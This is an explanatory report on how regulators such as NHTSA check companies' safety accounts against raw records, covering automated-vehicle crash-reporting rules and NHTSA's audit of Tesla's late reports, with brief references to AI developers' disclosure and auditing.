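# Regulators' access to raw logs and data as a check on what developers report

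## Why would a regulator want the records behind a company's account?

Safety regulators get much of their knowledge of accidents and near-misses from the companies they regulate. A carmaker, nuclear plant operator or AI developer runs the system, stores its data and writes up what went wrong. Some regulators can also obtain the raw record, meaning the data a system captures as events happen (sensor logs, video, the transcript of a test) before anyone selects from it or summarises it. Their methods range from sending a letter asking for the video of a single crash to keeping an inspector at the site all year.

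A regulator would want the records because the company holds the data, decides which parts to report and usually gains if the regulator views the event favorably. The company's account can be one-sided even if no one is dishonest. A safety team that believes in its product will tend to pick the facts that support it, and lawyers who expect a lawsuit will trim the rest.

AI developers are in the same position as carmakers. They know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Policymakers often cannot see this information, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). When disclosure is voluntary, companies tend to share what serves their interests. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which compares how open AI companies are, only 4 of 13 companies tested for risks before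 release and published the results at release. Companies were more willing to share results on capabilities, which help sell a model, than findings about risk, which can help someone sue. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe this as companies "checking their own homework" and point to the poor record of that approach in other industries.

### Self-certification and approval before sale

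In the United States, carmakers self-certify new cars. Under the U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance* section, the manufacturer certifies at delivery that the vehicle meets federal safety standards. It may not do so if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material way. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, does not issue approvals but checks compliance afterwards. *OVSC Mission*, NHTSA's 2013 description of its compliance office, describes how the office buys new cars from dealers, has contract laboratories test them against a written procedure, and opens an investigation if a car appears to fail. Because the cars come from dealers, the manufacturer cannot choose which ones are tested.

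The checks are few, though, and they concern hardware. NHTSA's *Office of Vehicle Safety Compliance Quarterly Metrics* record 118 vehicle tests in the four quarters to March 2025. The standards in the 2013 document range from brake hoses to roof strength, and none of them covers how well software drives. To judge that, NHTSA depends heavily on what it learns once the cars are on the road.

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no conventional steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and told NHTSA that it had certified the cars itself. The same day NHTSA opened an audit query, its term for an investigation into whether a company has met its legal duties. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes an investigation into the process and technical data Tesla relied on, including how far Tesla had decided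 that certain standards do not apply to such a car. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox had instead petitioned NHTSA and won approval in July, as Stan reported in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (2026). NHTSA learned Tesla's conclusion from the certificate and now wants to see how the company reached it.

*Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*, from the European road-safety group ETSC, describes the European Union's system of type approval, in which an authority verifies that a vehicle complies before anyone may market it. One weakness is that the manufacturer supplies the dozen or more pre-production cars for the tests, according to EUbusiness, and national checks on cars already on sale were once "virtually non-existent". A later reform let the European Commission test vehicles itself and fine makers up to €30,000 for each non-compliant one, as the Council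 of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars* explains. The American regulator checks later than the European authority does, but on a car the maker did not choose.

Neither arrangement guarantees a record of how an automated car behaves in traffic. Global rules that a UN vehicle forum approved in June 2026 would require each car to carry a data store whose safety-relevant contents are available for oversight, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The companion regulation for countries that use type approval is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) received it on 28 July, and governments then have six months to object.

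### Five levels of evidence

Financial auditors also have to judge a company largely from its own records, and they have rules about which evidence to trust more. The US standard is *AS 1105*, issued by the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It treats evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and originals as more reliable than copies. Asking the company's staff is never enough by itself. An auditor who uses the company's own data must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep it so.

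For a safety regulator, those principles suggest five levels of evidence: a written narrative, a structured report, internal documents, raw records, and the regulator's own test of the system. To see how they differ, suppose a robotaxi strikes a cyclist while turning right at night. The car's automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, so there is no driver to interview.

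The operator might write in its narrative of the event that the vehicle was turning right on a green light when it made contact with a cyclist, that the vehicle braked, and that the cyclist reported a minor injury. All of this could be true, but the operator has chosen where the narrative starts and stops, and it can leave out anything the regulator does not know to ask about.

A structured report has fixed fields. NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021 and since amended, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, using both fixed fields and a free-text narrative. For the invented crash, the form also records that it was dark, that the car was going 14 miles per hour beforehand and that no airbag fired. The regulator can see which fields were left blank and can count similar crashes across companies. But the operator still judges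 whether an event is reportable, which box fits and when "unknown" is a fair answer. The injury recorded as minor may also have turned out to be a broken wrist by the next morning.

Internal documents show what people at the company knew and when. In this case, an engineer noted in a ticket that the software had lost track of cyclists in the dark twice in the previous month and that a fix was waiting for the next release. Neither the narrative nor the form had a place for that. But such documents are still somebody's interpretation, and the company normally runs the search for them and may withhold its lawyers' advice. Engineers may also write less in their tickets if they expect a regulator to read them.

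With the raw record, the regulator can reconstruct the crash. The logs show that the cyclist was in the camera's view for four seconds. The software switched its label between "cyclist" and "unknown object" several times, and the brakes came on 0.3 seconds before contact. At 14 miles per hour, a car covers about 6.3 metres a second. Braking firmly, at 6 metres per second squared, it stops in about one second and 3.3 metres. If the car had braked 1.5 seconds before the point of contact, it would have stopped well short. Instead it hit the cyclist at about 10 miles per hour, so the company's account that "the vehicle braked", though true, was nearly useless.

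Companies also shape the raw records, mostly before anything happens, by deciding what a system stores, how long it keeps the data, and what it sends back to the company. One example is telemetry, the data that a vehicle automatically transmits to its maker. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, found that Tesla largely received crash data only when an airbag or a similar explosive device had fired. Airbags deploy in 18 percent of the crashes that police report. Tesla can also miss crashes, including severe ones, because of a broken antenna or a missing phone signal, and NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned of through telemetry.

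At the last level, the regulator runs the system itself. It sends a dummy cyclist across the robotaxi's path on a closed track, twenty times by night and twenty by day, and the car brakes late in seven of the night runs and none of the day runs. The regulator now knows that the crash was no fluke, which a single log could not establish. But it has learned nothing more about the night of the crash, and the operator may have changed the software since. Dealers don't sell this robotaxi, so the regulator probably has to ask the operator for one, which alerts the operator to the test. Auditors face a similar problem, and the PCAOB standard cautions that people may carry out a procedure differently when they are being watched.

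The Autopilot investigation allows a rough comparison of how much raw records add to a company's account. Autopilot is Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver must supervise. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in two batches. For the first 446, it studied video, data logs and event data recorders, which store data from the last moments before an impact, in depth. For the other 510, it worked primarily from Tesla's narratives and had video and logs for only some. The two batches led to similar conclusions, and NHTSA set aside a similar share of each as indeterminate (66 crashes in the first and 65 in the second). This suggests that narratives have some value, although NHTSA had already learned from the first batch what to look for.

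The records allowed measurements that a narrative could hardly have supplied. NHTSA could work out how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view in 109 frontal crashes, and in 59 of them it was five seconds or more. The detailed review also produced findings in the company's favor. NHTSA excluded 83 of the 446 crashes because another vehicle was at fault and 31 because Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash. In its own drives, NHTSA found that Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand and then switched its steering off, unlike the rival systems that NHTSA tested.

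For AI models, the closest equivalent to a crash log is the log of an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues propose a comparable scale of four assurance levels for AI audits, with the auditor taking less on the company's word at each higher level. They place the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest level and judge that the top two are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company.

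### Three ways for an account to be wrong

When the record contradicts the account, the company may have made a false statement. If the operator in the invented case had written that the cyclist rode through a red light, but the video showed that the light was green, no further context would make that statement true.

A true but selective account is harder to identify than a false one. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a case about what companies tell investors, the US Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from silence. A half-truth, in the Court's words as JD Supra quotes them, is accurate as far as it goes "while omitting critical qualifying information". Under the fraud rule at issue, only a half-truth is grounds for a lawsuit. A safety regulator can be stricter, because a company with a duty to report breaks it by saying nothing. After a Cruise robotaxi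 dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, the company left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA.

A company can also use definitions to select what it reports. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, two senators drew on a Reuters investigation to accuse Tesla of doing this in its published safety statistics. According to the letter, from Senator Markey's office (2026), Tesla attributes a crash to its "Full Self-Driving" software only if the software was active within five seconds of the impact, while the Standing General Order uses thirty. If a driver takes over twelve seconds before a crash, the crash therefore counts under NHTSA's order but is left out of Tesla's figure. The senators also objected that Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with a federal count of crashes that ended with a tow truck, which includes many milder crashes. Such a comparison can make a company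 look safer than it is even if each number is correct, and only someone with the underlying data can redo it.

The remaining possibility is an honest mistake caused by poor data collection. Honda failed to report 1,729 claims of death and injury between 2003 and 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2015). NHTSA's *Consent Order* lists three reasons that Honda gave. Staff had not properly entered the date on which a claim arrived, so the system skipped it; coding faults dropped other claims; and Honda had interpreted "notice received" in the rule as excluding certain documents from third parties. The first two are data faults, while the third is a judgement that reduced the count. The order contains no finding that Honda meant to hide anything, yet Honda paid $35 million for these omissions and another $35 million for unreported warranty claims and similar items. It also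 had to check whether any of the missing cases involved ruptured airbag inflators, a defect then under investigation.

When a crash report doesn't arrive, a regulator can't tell from its absence whether the company concealed the crash or miscoded it. According to NHTSA (2025), for example, Tesla attributed a series of late crash reports to a data-collection fault that has since been fixed. Raw records can show that a company's account is wrong or incomplete. To find out why, a regulator usually has to examine internal documents or question the company under oath, which NHTSA does through what it calls a special order. If the fault was in the data collection itself, there may be no raw record, and police reports and public complaints become the better source.

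### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

Regulators do not always publish the records they obtain. In July 2025 NHTSA asked Tesla about its new robotaxi service in Austin, including the size of the fleet. Tesla answered in meetings but asked for confidential treatment, and Bloomberg's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reported that no public version of the answers existed. Companies usually justify such requests by saying that the material is confidential business information and that releasing it would harm them commercially.

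Access to a company's records lets an agency with legal powers check what the company told it. Public disclosure also lets researchers, journalists and injured people check the company's account, and see whether the agency did its job. Without that disclosure, the senators had to ask NHTSA in their letter whether it had ever requested the data behind Tesla's safety claims.

There are decent reasons to keep some of this material private. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details of AI safety and security are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They would give the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and give outsiders a summary or redacted version. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on outside assessors who work inside AI companies, sets out four options for what to publish: nothing, only the fact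 that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. Publishing less lowers the risk of a leak and may make developers more willing to let assessors in. But if the public learns only that a review took place, nobody outside can judge whether the developer dealt with what the assessors found.

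## What must companies tell NHTSA about automated vehicle crashes?

Before 2021, NHTSA had no reliable way to learn about crashes involving automated driving. Its older early-warning rules covered only some deaths and injuries, and only after someone had alleged a defect. Manufacturers reported these quarterly without identifying which cars had automated systems, and robotaxi operators that made no vehicles generally didn't have to report to NHTSA at all. The agency needed the Standing General Order because of these gaps, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

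NHTSA's legal authority comes from section 30166 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, which lets it order "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". The agency uses special orders to question particular companies and the general order to make the same continuing demand of every company on a list. The list had 106 companies by May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order. They are carmakers, suppliers of automated driving equipment and software, and operators of vehicles with automated driving systems. Car owners, independent dealers and public bodies do not have to report.

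### Which crashes count

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, sets the current reporting rules. It defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. A car that touches nothing can still count as involved if its steering or braking contributed to another vehicle's collision. A crash is reportable only if the automated system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. Trying to switch the system on counts as engagement, even if the system did not turn on.

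The reporting deadline runs from when the company has notice of the crash, regardless of when the crash happened. Notice means information from any source and in any form, including a news story, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a signal from the car. A carmaker that first learns of a March crash from a lawsuit in September is on time if it reports within five days of learning of it. The company has to report even if it has not verified the facts. This makes early reports rough, but it stops a company from finishing its own investigation before telling NHTSA about the crash.

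Companies must report the more serious crashes within five calendar days. These are crashes in which someone died or went to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, a crash also qualifies if any vehicle has to be towed. Operators and makers of these systems must also report many lesser crashes by the 15th of the following month. A lesser crash counts if the damage will probably exceed $1,000, if the automated vehicle was the only one involved, or if it hit another vehicle or object. The monthly requirement does not apply to Level 2 driver assistance. NHTSA is stricter with automated driving systems because no human driver is supervising them.

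The company fills in a web form with the vehicle's make, model and identification number, the type of road, what the vehicle hit, how it was moving beforehand, the worst injury alleged and whether the police are investigating. It also states whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (the conditions its system is built for), indicates what data are available and writes a narrative. The company does not submit the video or logs unless NHTSA asks for them.

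For a crash on the five-day list, the company must send an update by the 15th of the next month if it receives materially new information about any of nine fields. In the invented crash described earlier, the robotaxi struck a cyclist, so the operator would have had five days to report it, however minor the injury seemed. If the operator then heard about the broken wrist, it would have to correct the severity, but it would not have to phone the cyclist to ask. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, confirms that companies do not have to take further steps to gather details.

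A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139.4 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA can also ask the Justice Department to sue to compel a response. If each late report is one violation, a company reaches the cap after about 5,000 days of lateness across all its reports, such as 100 reports each 50 days late. A large carmaker can therefore easily absorb the fine for a single late report, but a systematic failure could be very expensive, which is why NHTSA's investigation of late reports from Tesla matters.

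### From one day to five

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) gave companies one day to report serious crashes and required monthly reports of all other crashes involving automated driving systems. That August, the *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) moved the reports to a new website but did not change the order's substance.

The next version took effect in May 2023. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) lists its main changes as a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and a revised definition of "engaged". Companies now had five days to report a crash if the only trigger was an airbag or a tow truck, and one day if somebody died or went to hospital or if the crash involved a vulnerable road user. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) also required every company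 to file at least one report a month, even if it had no crashes.

Early in the second Trump administration there was speculation that NHTSA would repeal the order. As Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* recounts, the agency instead kept the structure and eased the obligations. The third amendment changed the following:

| | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
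| Death or hospital treatment | Report in one day, update within ten | Report in five days |
| Vulnerable road user | Any involvement, in one day | Only if a vehicle struck the person, in five days |
| Tow truck, with no other trigger | Five days for both kinds of system | Five days for automated driving systems, no report for Level 2 |
| Other crashes of automated driving systems | All of them, monthly | Monthly, but not minor ones in which another vehicle hit the automated one |
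| Crash known to several companies | Each company reports | One company reports, unless another has materially different information |
| Month with no crashes | Company confirms that it has nothing to report | No report |
| Updates | Any materially new information | New information about nine fields |

NHTSA also removed some fields from the form. The changes affect Level 2 cars most. Suppose a driver using a Level 2 system hits a guardrail and the car has to be towed, but no airbag deploys and the driver sees a family doctor the next day. The carmaker had to report such a crash in 2024 but no longer has to.

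NHTSA's reasons are mostly about effort. Companies had complained that a one-day deadline meant keeping staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. The agency adds that most companies contact it directly about particularly noteworthy crashes anyway. That is a decent argument for five days, though it relies on companies to judge which crashes are noteworthy. For minor collisions, NHTSA concluded from thousands of reports since 2021 that those about "fender benders" were less likely to contain information it could act on. It accepts that an automated vehicle can contribute to a crash while standing still, and it still receives reports of such crashes if they are serious.

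The case for ending the other duties is weaker. When an operator and a software developer both had to report the same crash, NHTSA could roughly check each account against the other. The agency found that duplicate reports offered little investigative value and sometimes confused its staff, which may well be true of most of them. The monthly confirmation that there was nothing to report was also useful because it committed a company to a statement that could turn out to be false. Now NHTSA receives nothing, whether the company had no crashes or failed to report them.

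Complying with the order has never been very expensive. NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on it, down from 31,319 under the earlier version. That covers 9,574 submissions at two hours each, for about $2.4 million in labor across the industry. This averages roughly $22,000 a year for each of the expected 110 companies, although a few large carmakers and robotaxi operators will account for much of the total.

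NHTSA received fourteen comments on renewing the order, and most favored keeping it with changes. NHTSA lists Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, among the commenters who objected to the definitions of "crash" and "notice", and among those concerned about how much of the reports the public can see and how anyone can verify that they are accurate and complete. NHTSA kept both definitions and pointed out that notice can come from any source, not only a car's telemetry. To find crashes that companies failed to report, it compares their reports with police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints.

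Other commenters wanted independent verification of the reports. NHTSA declined, because checking each report first would mean learning of crashes later, when the evidence is less fresh, and because it can investigate when necessary. The agency also said that federal law prevents it from giving confidential business information to outsiders, including state governments. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three fields, but one of them is the narrative, which Tesla regularly redacts.

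### Where the order stands in late 2026

The third amendment, issued on 24 April 2025, lasts three years, until April 2028. NHTSA also needs a separate approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal demands for information. OMB last gave a three-year approval on 6 March 2023. In March 2026 NHTSA asked to extend a "currently approved" collection, but in the notice of 26 May it asked to reinstate a "previously approved" one.

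The changed wording suggests that the approval lapsed in between. A lapse could matter if NHTSA tries to penalise a company over a report due during the gap, because nobody has to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid OMB number. Companies kept reporting, and NHTSA's published files run to 15 May 2026. It is unclear whether OMB has since granted the approval.

NHTSA also plans a regulation that would make the order permanent. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, the agency had announced that it would publish a proposal in November, apparently November 2025. In May 2026 it was still planning the rule and would not commit to publishing a proposal. For now, companies report under a temporary order that NHTSA has already relaxed once.

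### Crashes and near misses that never reach NHTSA

A company only has to report crashes it knows about. Robotaxis carry many cameras and other sensors, and their operators usually learn of a crash quickly. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some send very little data to their maker. The maker may then learn of a crash weeks later from a complaint, or not at all. NHTSA warns that a company with better telemetry may report more crashes simply because it knows of more.

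Two carmakers with equally safe driver assistance could each have 100 reportable crashes in a year. If one learns of 90 through automatic signals from its cars, and the other learns of 30 because it relies on its customers to report them, the first will look three times as dangerous in NHTSA's files. The order gives the second carmaker no reason to improve its telemetry, and arguably discourages it from doing so.

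Severe crashes can be among the hardest to detect automatically, as the broken antennas in the Autopilot investigation suggested. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote in a June 2026 letter on Tesla's safety statistics that the company's automated system receives no data when a crash destroys the car's communications equipment. This has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes.

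The police, the press or a lawyer will usually alert the company to a fatal crash, but the company may have no sign that the automated system was on. If the driver is dead and the car sent no data, the company may have no grounds to report the crash under the order until investigators recover data from the wreck.

The order does not require companies to report events without an impact, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine, driving past a stopped school bus or narrowly missing a child, unless the event contributes to somebody else's crash. In July 2026 the US transport department urged developers to stop their vehicles from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. The senators want companies to report such interference, along with traffic violations, sudden stops and dangerous encounters with pedestrians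 and cyclists.

NHTSA rejected a duty to report near misses because it would add to companies' work. Near misses are also harder to define than crashes, since each company might set a different threshold for "near". Definition is much less of a problem for incidents such as an automated vehicle blocking an ambulance. NHTSA can investigate such incidents, but it has to learn of them from complaints, the news or voluntary reports from the company.

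### Why crash counts cannot rank two fleets

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. Without that, a crash count says very little about safety. Take two invented robotaxi fleets over one year:

| | Crashes | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A, total | 20 | 10 million | 2.0 |
| Fleet A, highways | 14 | 9 million | 1.6 |
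| Fleet A, city streets | 6 | 1 million | 6.0 |
| Fleet B, all on city streets | 8 | 2 million | 4.0 |

Fleet B had 8 crashes to Fleet A's 20, but Fleet A crashed half as often per mile because it drove 10 million miles and Fleet B drove only 2 million. Had Fleet B driven 8 million miles, its rate would have been half of Fleet A's, so the counts can't show which fleet is safer without the mileage. Even rates per mile can mislead. Fleet A does most of its driving on highways, where crashes are rarer, and on city streets it does worse than Fleet B. Chance also affects numbers this small, since a fleet that averages 8 crashes a year can easily have 5 or 11.

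The number of crash reports is a poor measure of risk. NHTSA expects 5,425 reports a year of new crashes involving automated driving systems and 3,704 involving Level 2 systems, although millions of cars have Level 2 and far fewer have automated driving. These totals don't show that robotaxis cause more crashes than driver assistance does, because robotaxi operators have to report more kinds of crash and miss fewer of them.

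The missing mileage was central to the senators' letter. Tesla's finance chief had reportedly called a car using "Full Self-Driving" ten times safer than a human-driven one, and Elon Musk had used a chart to claim 85 percent fewer crashes. Markey and Blumenthal objected to the mismatched crash categories described earlier and to Tesla's comparison of its cars with the average car on American roads, which is much older and lacks many modern safety features. Some of the claimed advantage may therefore come from newer cars rather than the software.

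They also criticized Tesla's five-second window, because dangerous behavior by the software can make a driver take over moments before a collision. NHTSA says its own 30-second window allows for the handover between car and driver, and for drivers who are confused about which of them is in control. But at 60 miles per hour a car covers half a mile in 30 seconds, so the wider window will include some crashes caused entirely by the driver. Including them is acceptable in a system meant to flag crashes for a closer look, but less so in a statistic about what the software caused. In either case, somebody has to examine the raw record to learn why the driver took over.

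Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to collect mileage, fleet size, road type, operating conditions and the data behind any public safety claim. They also asked the agency to answer five questions by 6 July, including whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims, five-second window and reliance on telemetry.

NHTSA had stated its position three weeks before the senators' letter, in its reply to commenters. It wrote that the order is an early-warning mechanism for finding defects and that it did not design the order for "apples-to-apples" comparisons of different technologies. It said that adding mileage would change the order's focus and increase the burden, and that it can request mileage once it opens an investigation. The senators quoted this reply as confirmation that companies advertise safety statistics the federal regulator lacks the data to check.

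NHTSA's argument holds up for finding defects, because one crash in which a car fails to brake for a cyclist is worth investigating whatever the fleet's mileage. But the agency also uses the reports to follow crash trends, and it kept the 30-second window partly so that trends would remain comparable over time. Mileage is as necessary for interpreting a trend as it is for a ranking. If reports double in a year while miles driven triple, crashes per mile have fallen by a third, but NHTSA could not tell that from the reports.

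Reporting mileage need not add much work. NHTSA allows two hours for a crash report. If all 106 companies spent that long each month on a mileage figure, they would add about 2,500 hours a year, or 13 percent, to the reporting burden. Robotaxi operators could surely supply the figure, but some makers of Level 2 cars could not, because their cars do not report whether the system is on. A mileage rule might therefore have to start with automated driving systems.

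NHTSA may get comparable data from a separate project on assessing automated driving systems, which would include metrics to predict and track safety outcomes. The project is listed in the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda and is at the stage of seeking public comment. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the administration was also working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

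## How did NHTSA test Tesla's explanation for late reports?

On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query, AQ25002, into whether Tesla was complying with the Standing General Order. Agency staff had found numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more before Tesla reported them. Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. According to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), the document that opened the case, Tesla sent many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla blamed the delays on a data-collection fault that it said it had since fixed.

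NHTSA found the delays by reviewing Tesla's own reports, and NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists no consumer complaints for the case. But a long gap between a crash and a report does not prove a violation, because the deadline is counted from when the company has notice of the crash.

The explanation was also vague, since "data collection" could mean a fault in the car or a fault at Tesla. In a hypothetical case, an airbag deploys in a crash on 3 March and Tesla reports the crash on 25 July. If the car's modem was broken and Tesla first heard of the crash from a repair shop on 20 July, the report arrived on the last permitted day. If the car's signal reached Tesla's database on 3 March but went unread, the report was due on 8 March and arrived 139 days late. Tesla could argue that it had no notice until an employee saw the signal, although the order counts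 information in any form. If an employee had known about the crash since March, the data problem would not excuse the delay.

### What NHTSA asked in September

NHTSA sent Tesla seven requests on 25 September 2025, with answers due by 6 November. The agency's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists 123 crash reports with possible delays. For each one, NHTSA asked for the date Tesla first had notice, the reasons for the delay and every related document. Notice dates just before the filing dates would support Tesla's explanation, while dates close to the crashes would mean that Tesla had the information and did not act on it.

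On some reports, Tesla listed its source as "Other: Internal Data Process Review". This could mean a search through old data after engineers had repaired a fault, which would fit Tesla's account, or it could be a vague label for crashes that somebody at the company already knew about. NHTSA therefore asked what information the label referred to, what each relevant employee had done to find the crash, and when the first employee had learned of it. In the invented case, that last date would show whether nobody had read the signal or somebody had read it in March and not passed it on.

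In two of its requests, NHTSA asked how Tesla had identified reportable crashes since August 2021, who checked that the reports were complete, and how staff found out when a reporting system went down. If Tesla had no alarm for such failures, it is easier to believe that a fault went unnoticed for months, but the company looks careless. A fault lasting that long is harder to explain if Tesla had both an alarm and an office responsible for responding to it.

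NHTSA also asked for a chronology of outages in Tesla's database search tools and in the flow of data from its cars, including which reports each outage affected and whether the cause was technical or administrative. The agency could compare the outages with the dates of the late-reported crashes. A close match would support Tesla's account. If many of the crashes happened while the search tools and data flow were working, Tesla would need another explanation for those.

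NHTSA had preliminary information that faulty communication modules in some cars might have kept crash data from reaching Tesla. It asked which modules and reports were involved, who had examined the fault and when, and whether Tesla had changed the design or supplier. An engineering assessment from before the audit, followed by a new part, would be good evidence for Tesla, and stronger than an assessment written only after NHTSA began asking. A fault in a few cars could not explain 123 reports. NHTSA excluded modules damaged in the crash itself, the problem the senators later raised in their letter.

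NHTSA also required Tesla to give the date of and reason for each change to the software that searches its data for reportable crashes, and to say whether the change was permanent. A permanent repair shortly before the late reports arrived would support Tesla's claim that it had fixed the problem. A temporary patch would mean that Tesla had overstated the fix. If an earlier update had narrowed the search, Tesla would have caused the reporting gap itself, perhaps by accident.

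The request about customer claims was probably the most threatening to Tesla. NHTSA had received allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes with Autopilot or "Full Self-Driving" engaged, and that Tesla might not have reported them. It asked Tesla to list every reportable crash since 12 August 2021 that the company had learned of through consumer claims but never reported. Customers can complain even when a car's modem is broken, so a long list would show a failure that the data problem could not explain. An empty list would support Tesla, especially if NHTSA could check it against the allegations it already had.

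Tesla could withhold a document as legally privileged, but it had to list the document in a privilege log, with the date, the subject or title, the names and positions of the sender and recipients, and the reason the privilege applied. NHTSA could learn from the log without reading the document. For example, an entry for a memo to Tesla's lawyers about missed crash signals, written a year before the repair, would show that the company knew of the problem by then. The agency also said that it would not normally accept redactions within documents, and that Tesla had to send whatever it had by the original deadline even if it received an extension.

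Tesla risked the same daily penalties for an incomplete, inaccurate or late answer as for late crash reports, up to the same ceiling of about $139.4 million. If all 123 reports violated the order and NHTSA treated them as one series, the penalties would grow by about $3.4 million a day until they reached the ceiling after 41 days.

### The October letter

NHTSA sent a revised letter under the same reference number on 10 October, and Tesla answered that version. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), in its October form, covers the same 123 reports and keeps the privilege log and the penalties, but it differs in several ways:

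| | 25 September | 10 October |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 6 November | 21 November |
| Customer claims | List every reportable crash that Tesla had not reported | Explain how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits |
| Source labels | Explain "Internal Data Process Review" | Explain eight labels, including that one |
| Outages | Those affecting database search tools or data from cars | Any that may have affected reporting |
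| Redactions within documents | Not normally allowed | No such rule |
| Older data | No specific question | Confirm that Tesla has finished reviewing it |
| Remaining gaps | Only the list of customer claims | Name any data source for which reporting may be incomplete |
| Named crash | None | Explain why Tesla did not report a crash that killed four people |

NHTSA gave no reason for the changes in the letter. Losing the list of customer claims was a setback because NHTSA could have compared it with the reports on file and contacted the customers. A description of Tesla's process shows only how the process is supposed to work.

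NHTSA's new question asks what Tesla does when a customer or a lawsuit makes a claim that the car's data do not confirm. The question is still a good one because, if Tesla waits for the data to confirm a complaint, which the order does not allow, a broken modem can both block the automatic signal and keep Tesla from acting on the complaint.

The additional source labels include "Employee Verbal Notification", "E-mail request for data" and "NTSB" (the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes). This suggests that Tesla sometimes heard about a crash from a person or another agency. That is compatible with a data problem, since a company whose automatic detection has failed will learn of crashes in other ways. But Tesla would still have to show that it filed its report soon after the employee spoke up or the email arrived.

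The revised letter also describes the fault in more detail. NHTSA understood that some data sources had not been identifying crashes as Tesla intended, and that Tesla had begun searching the older data for crashes it should have reported. The agency asked whether Tesla had finished this search, seeking a definite statement that a crash discovered later could disprove.

The fatal crash had been in the news, so NHTSA knew of it independently of Tesla and could use it to test Tesla's process. Tesla had reportedly blamed a drunk driver. If Tesla replied that its driver assistance had not been engaged, the agency could ask for the data showing this. If the car had sent no data, Tesla would have to explain why it did not report the allegation anyway.

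### Tesla's answer

Tesla filed what it called an initial response on 21 November 2025, the day of the deadline. In Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), its lawyer asked NHTSA to keep the marked material confidential "in perpetuity", partly because it shows how Tesla identifies and investigates incidents. Neither Tesla's answers nor a finding by NHTSA appears to be public, more than a year after the audit opened. By contrast, the public consent order in the Honda case described earlier gave the company's reasons.

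Another investigation, into whether "Full Self-Driving" copes with glare, dust and other poor visibility, produced some evidence about Tesla's data. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that Tesla described limits in its internal data and labeling that prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led Tesla to under-report such crashes during part of the period under investigation. That makes an honest data problem more plausible, but it also suggests the problem went beyond late reports, because some crashes may never have been reported to NHTSA. Although the document is from March 2026, the limits may date from before Tesla's claimed repair, so they do not show that the repair failed.

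The visibility investigation also shows why delays matter. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and one of its listed crash reports is among the 123 in the audit. Another crash in the investigation killed someone in November 2023, but Tesla didn't report it until 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the system that detects poor visibility. Nobody can tell whether Tesla broke the deadline without knowing when it had notice of the crash, but for seven months the agency had no report from Tesla of this death, which was relevant to a possible defect.

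### Sworn answers about the Cybercab

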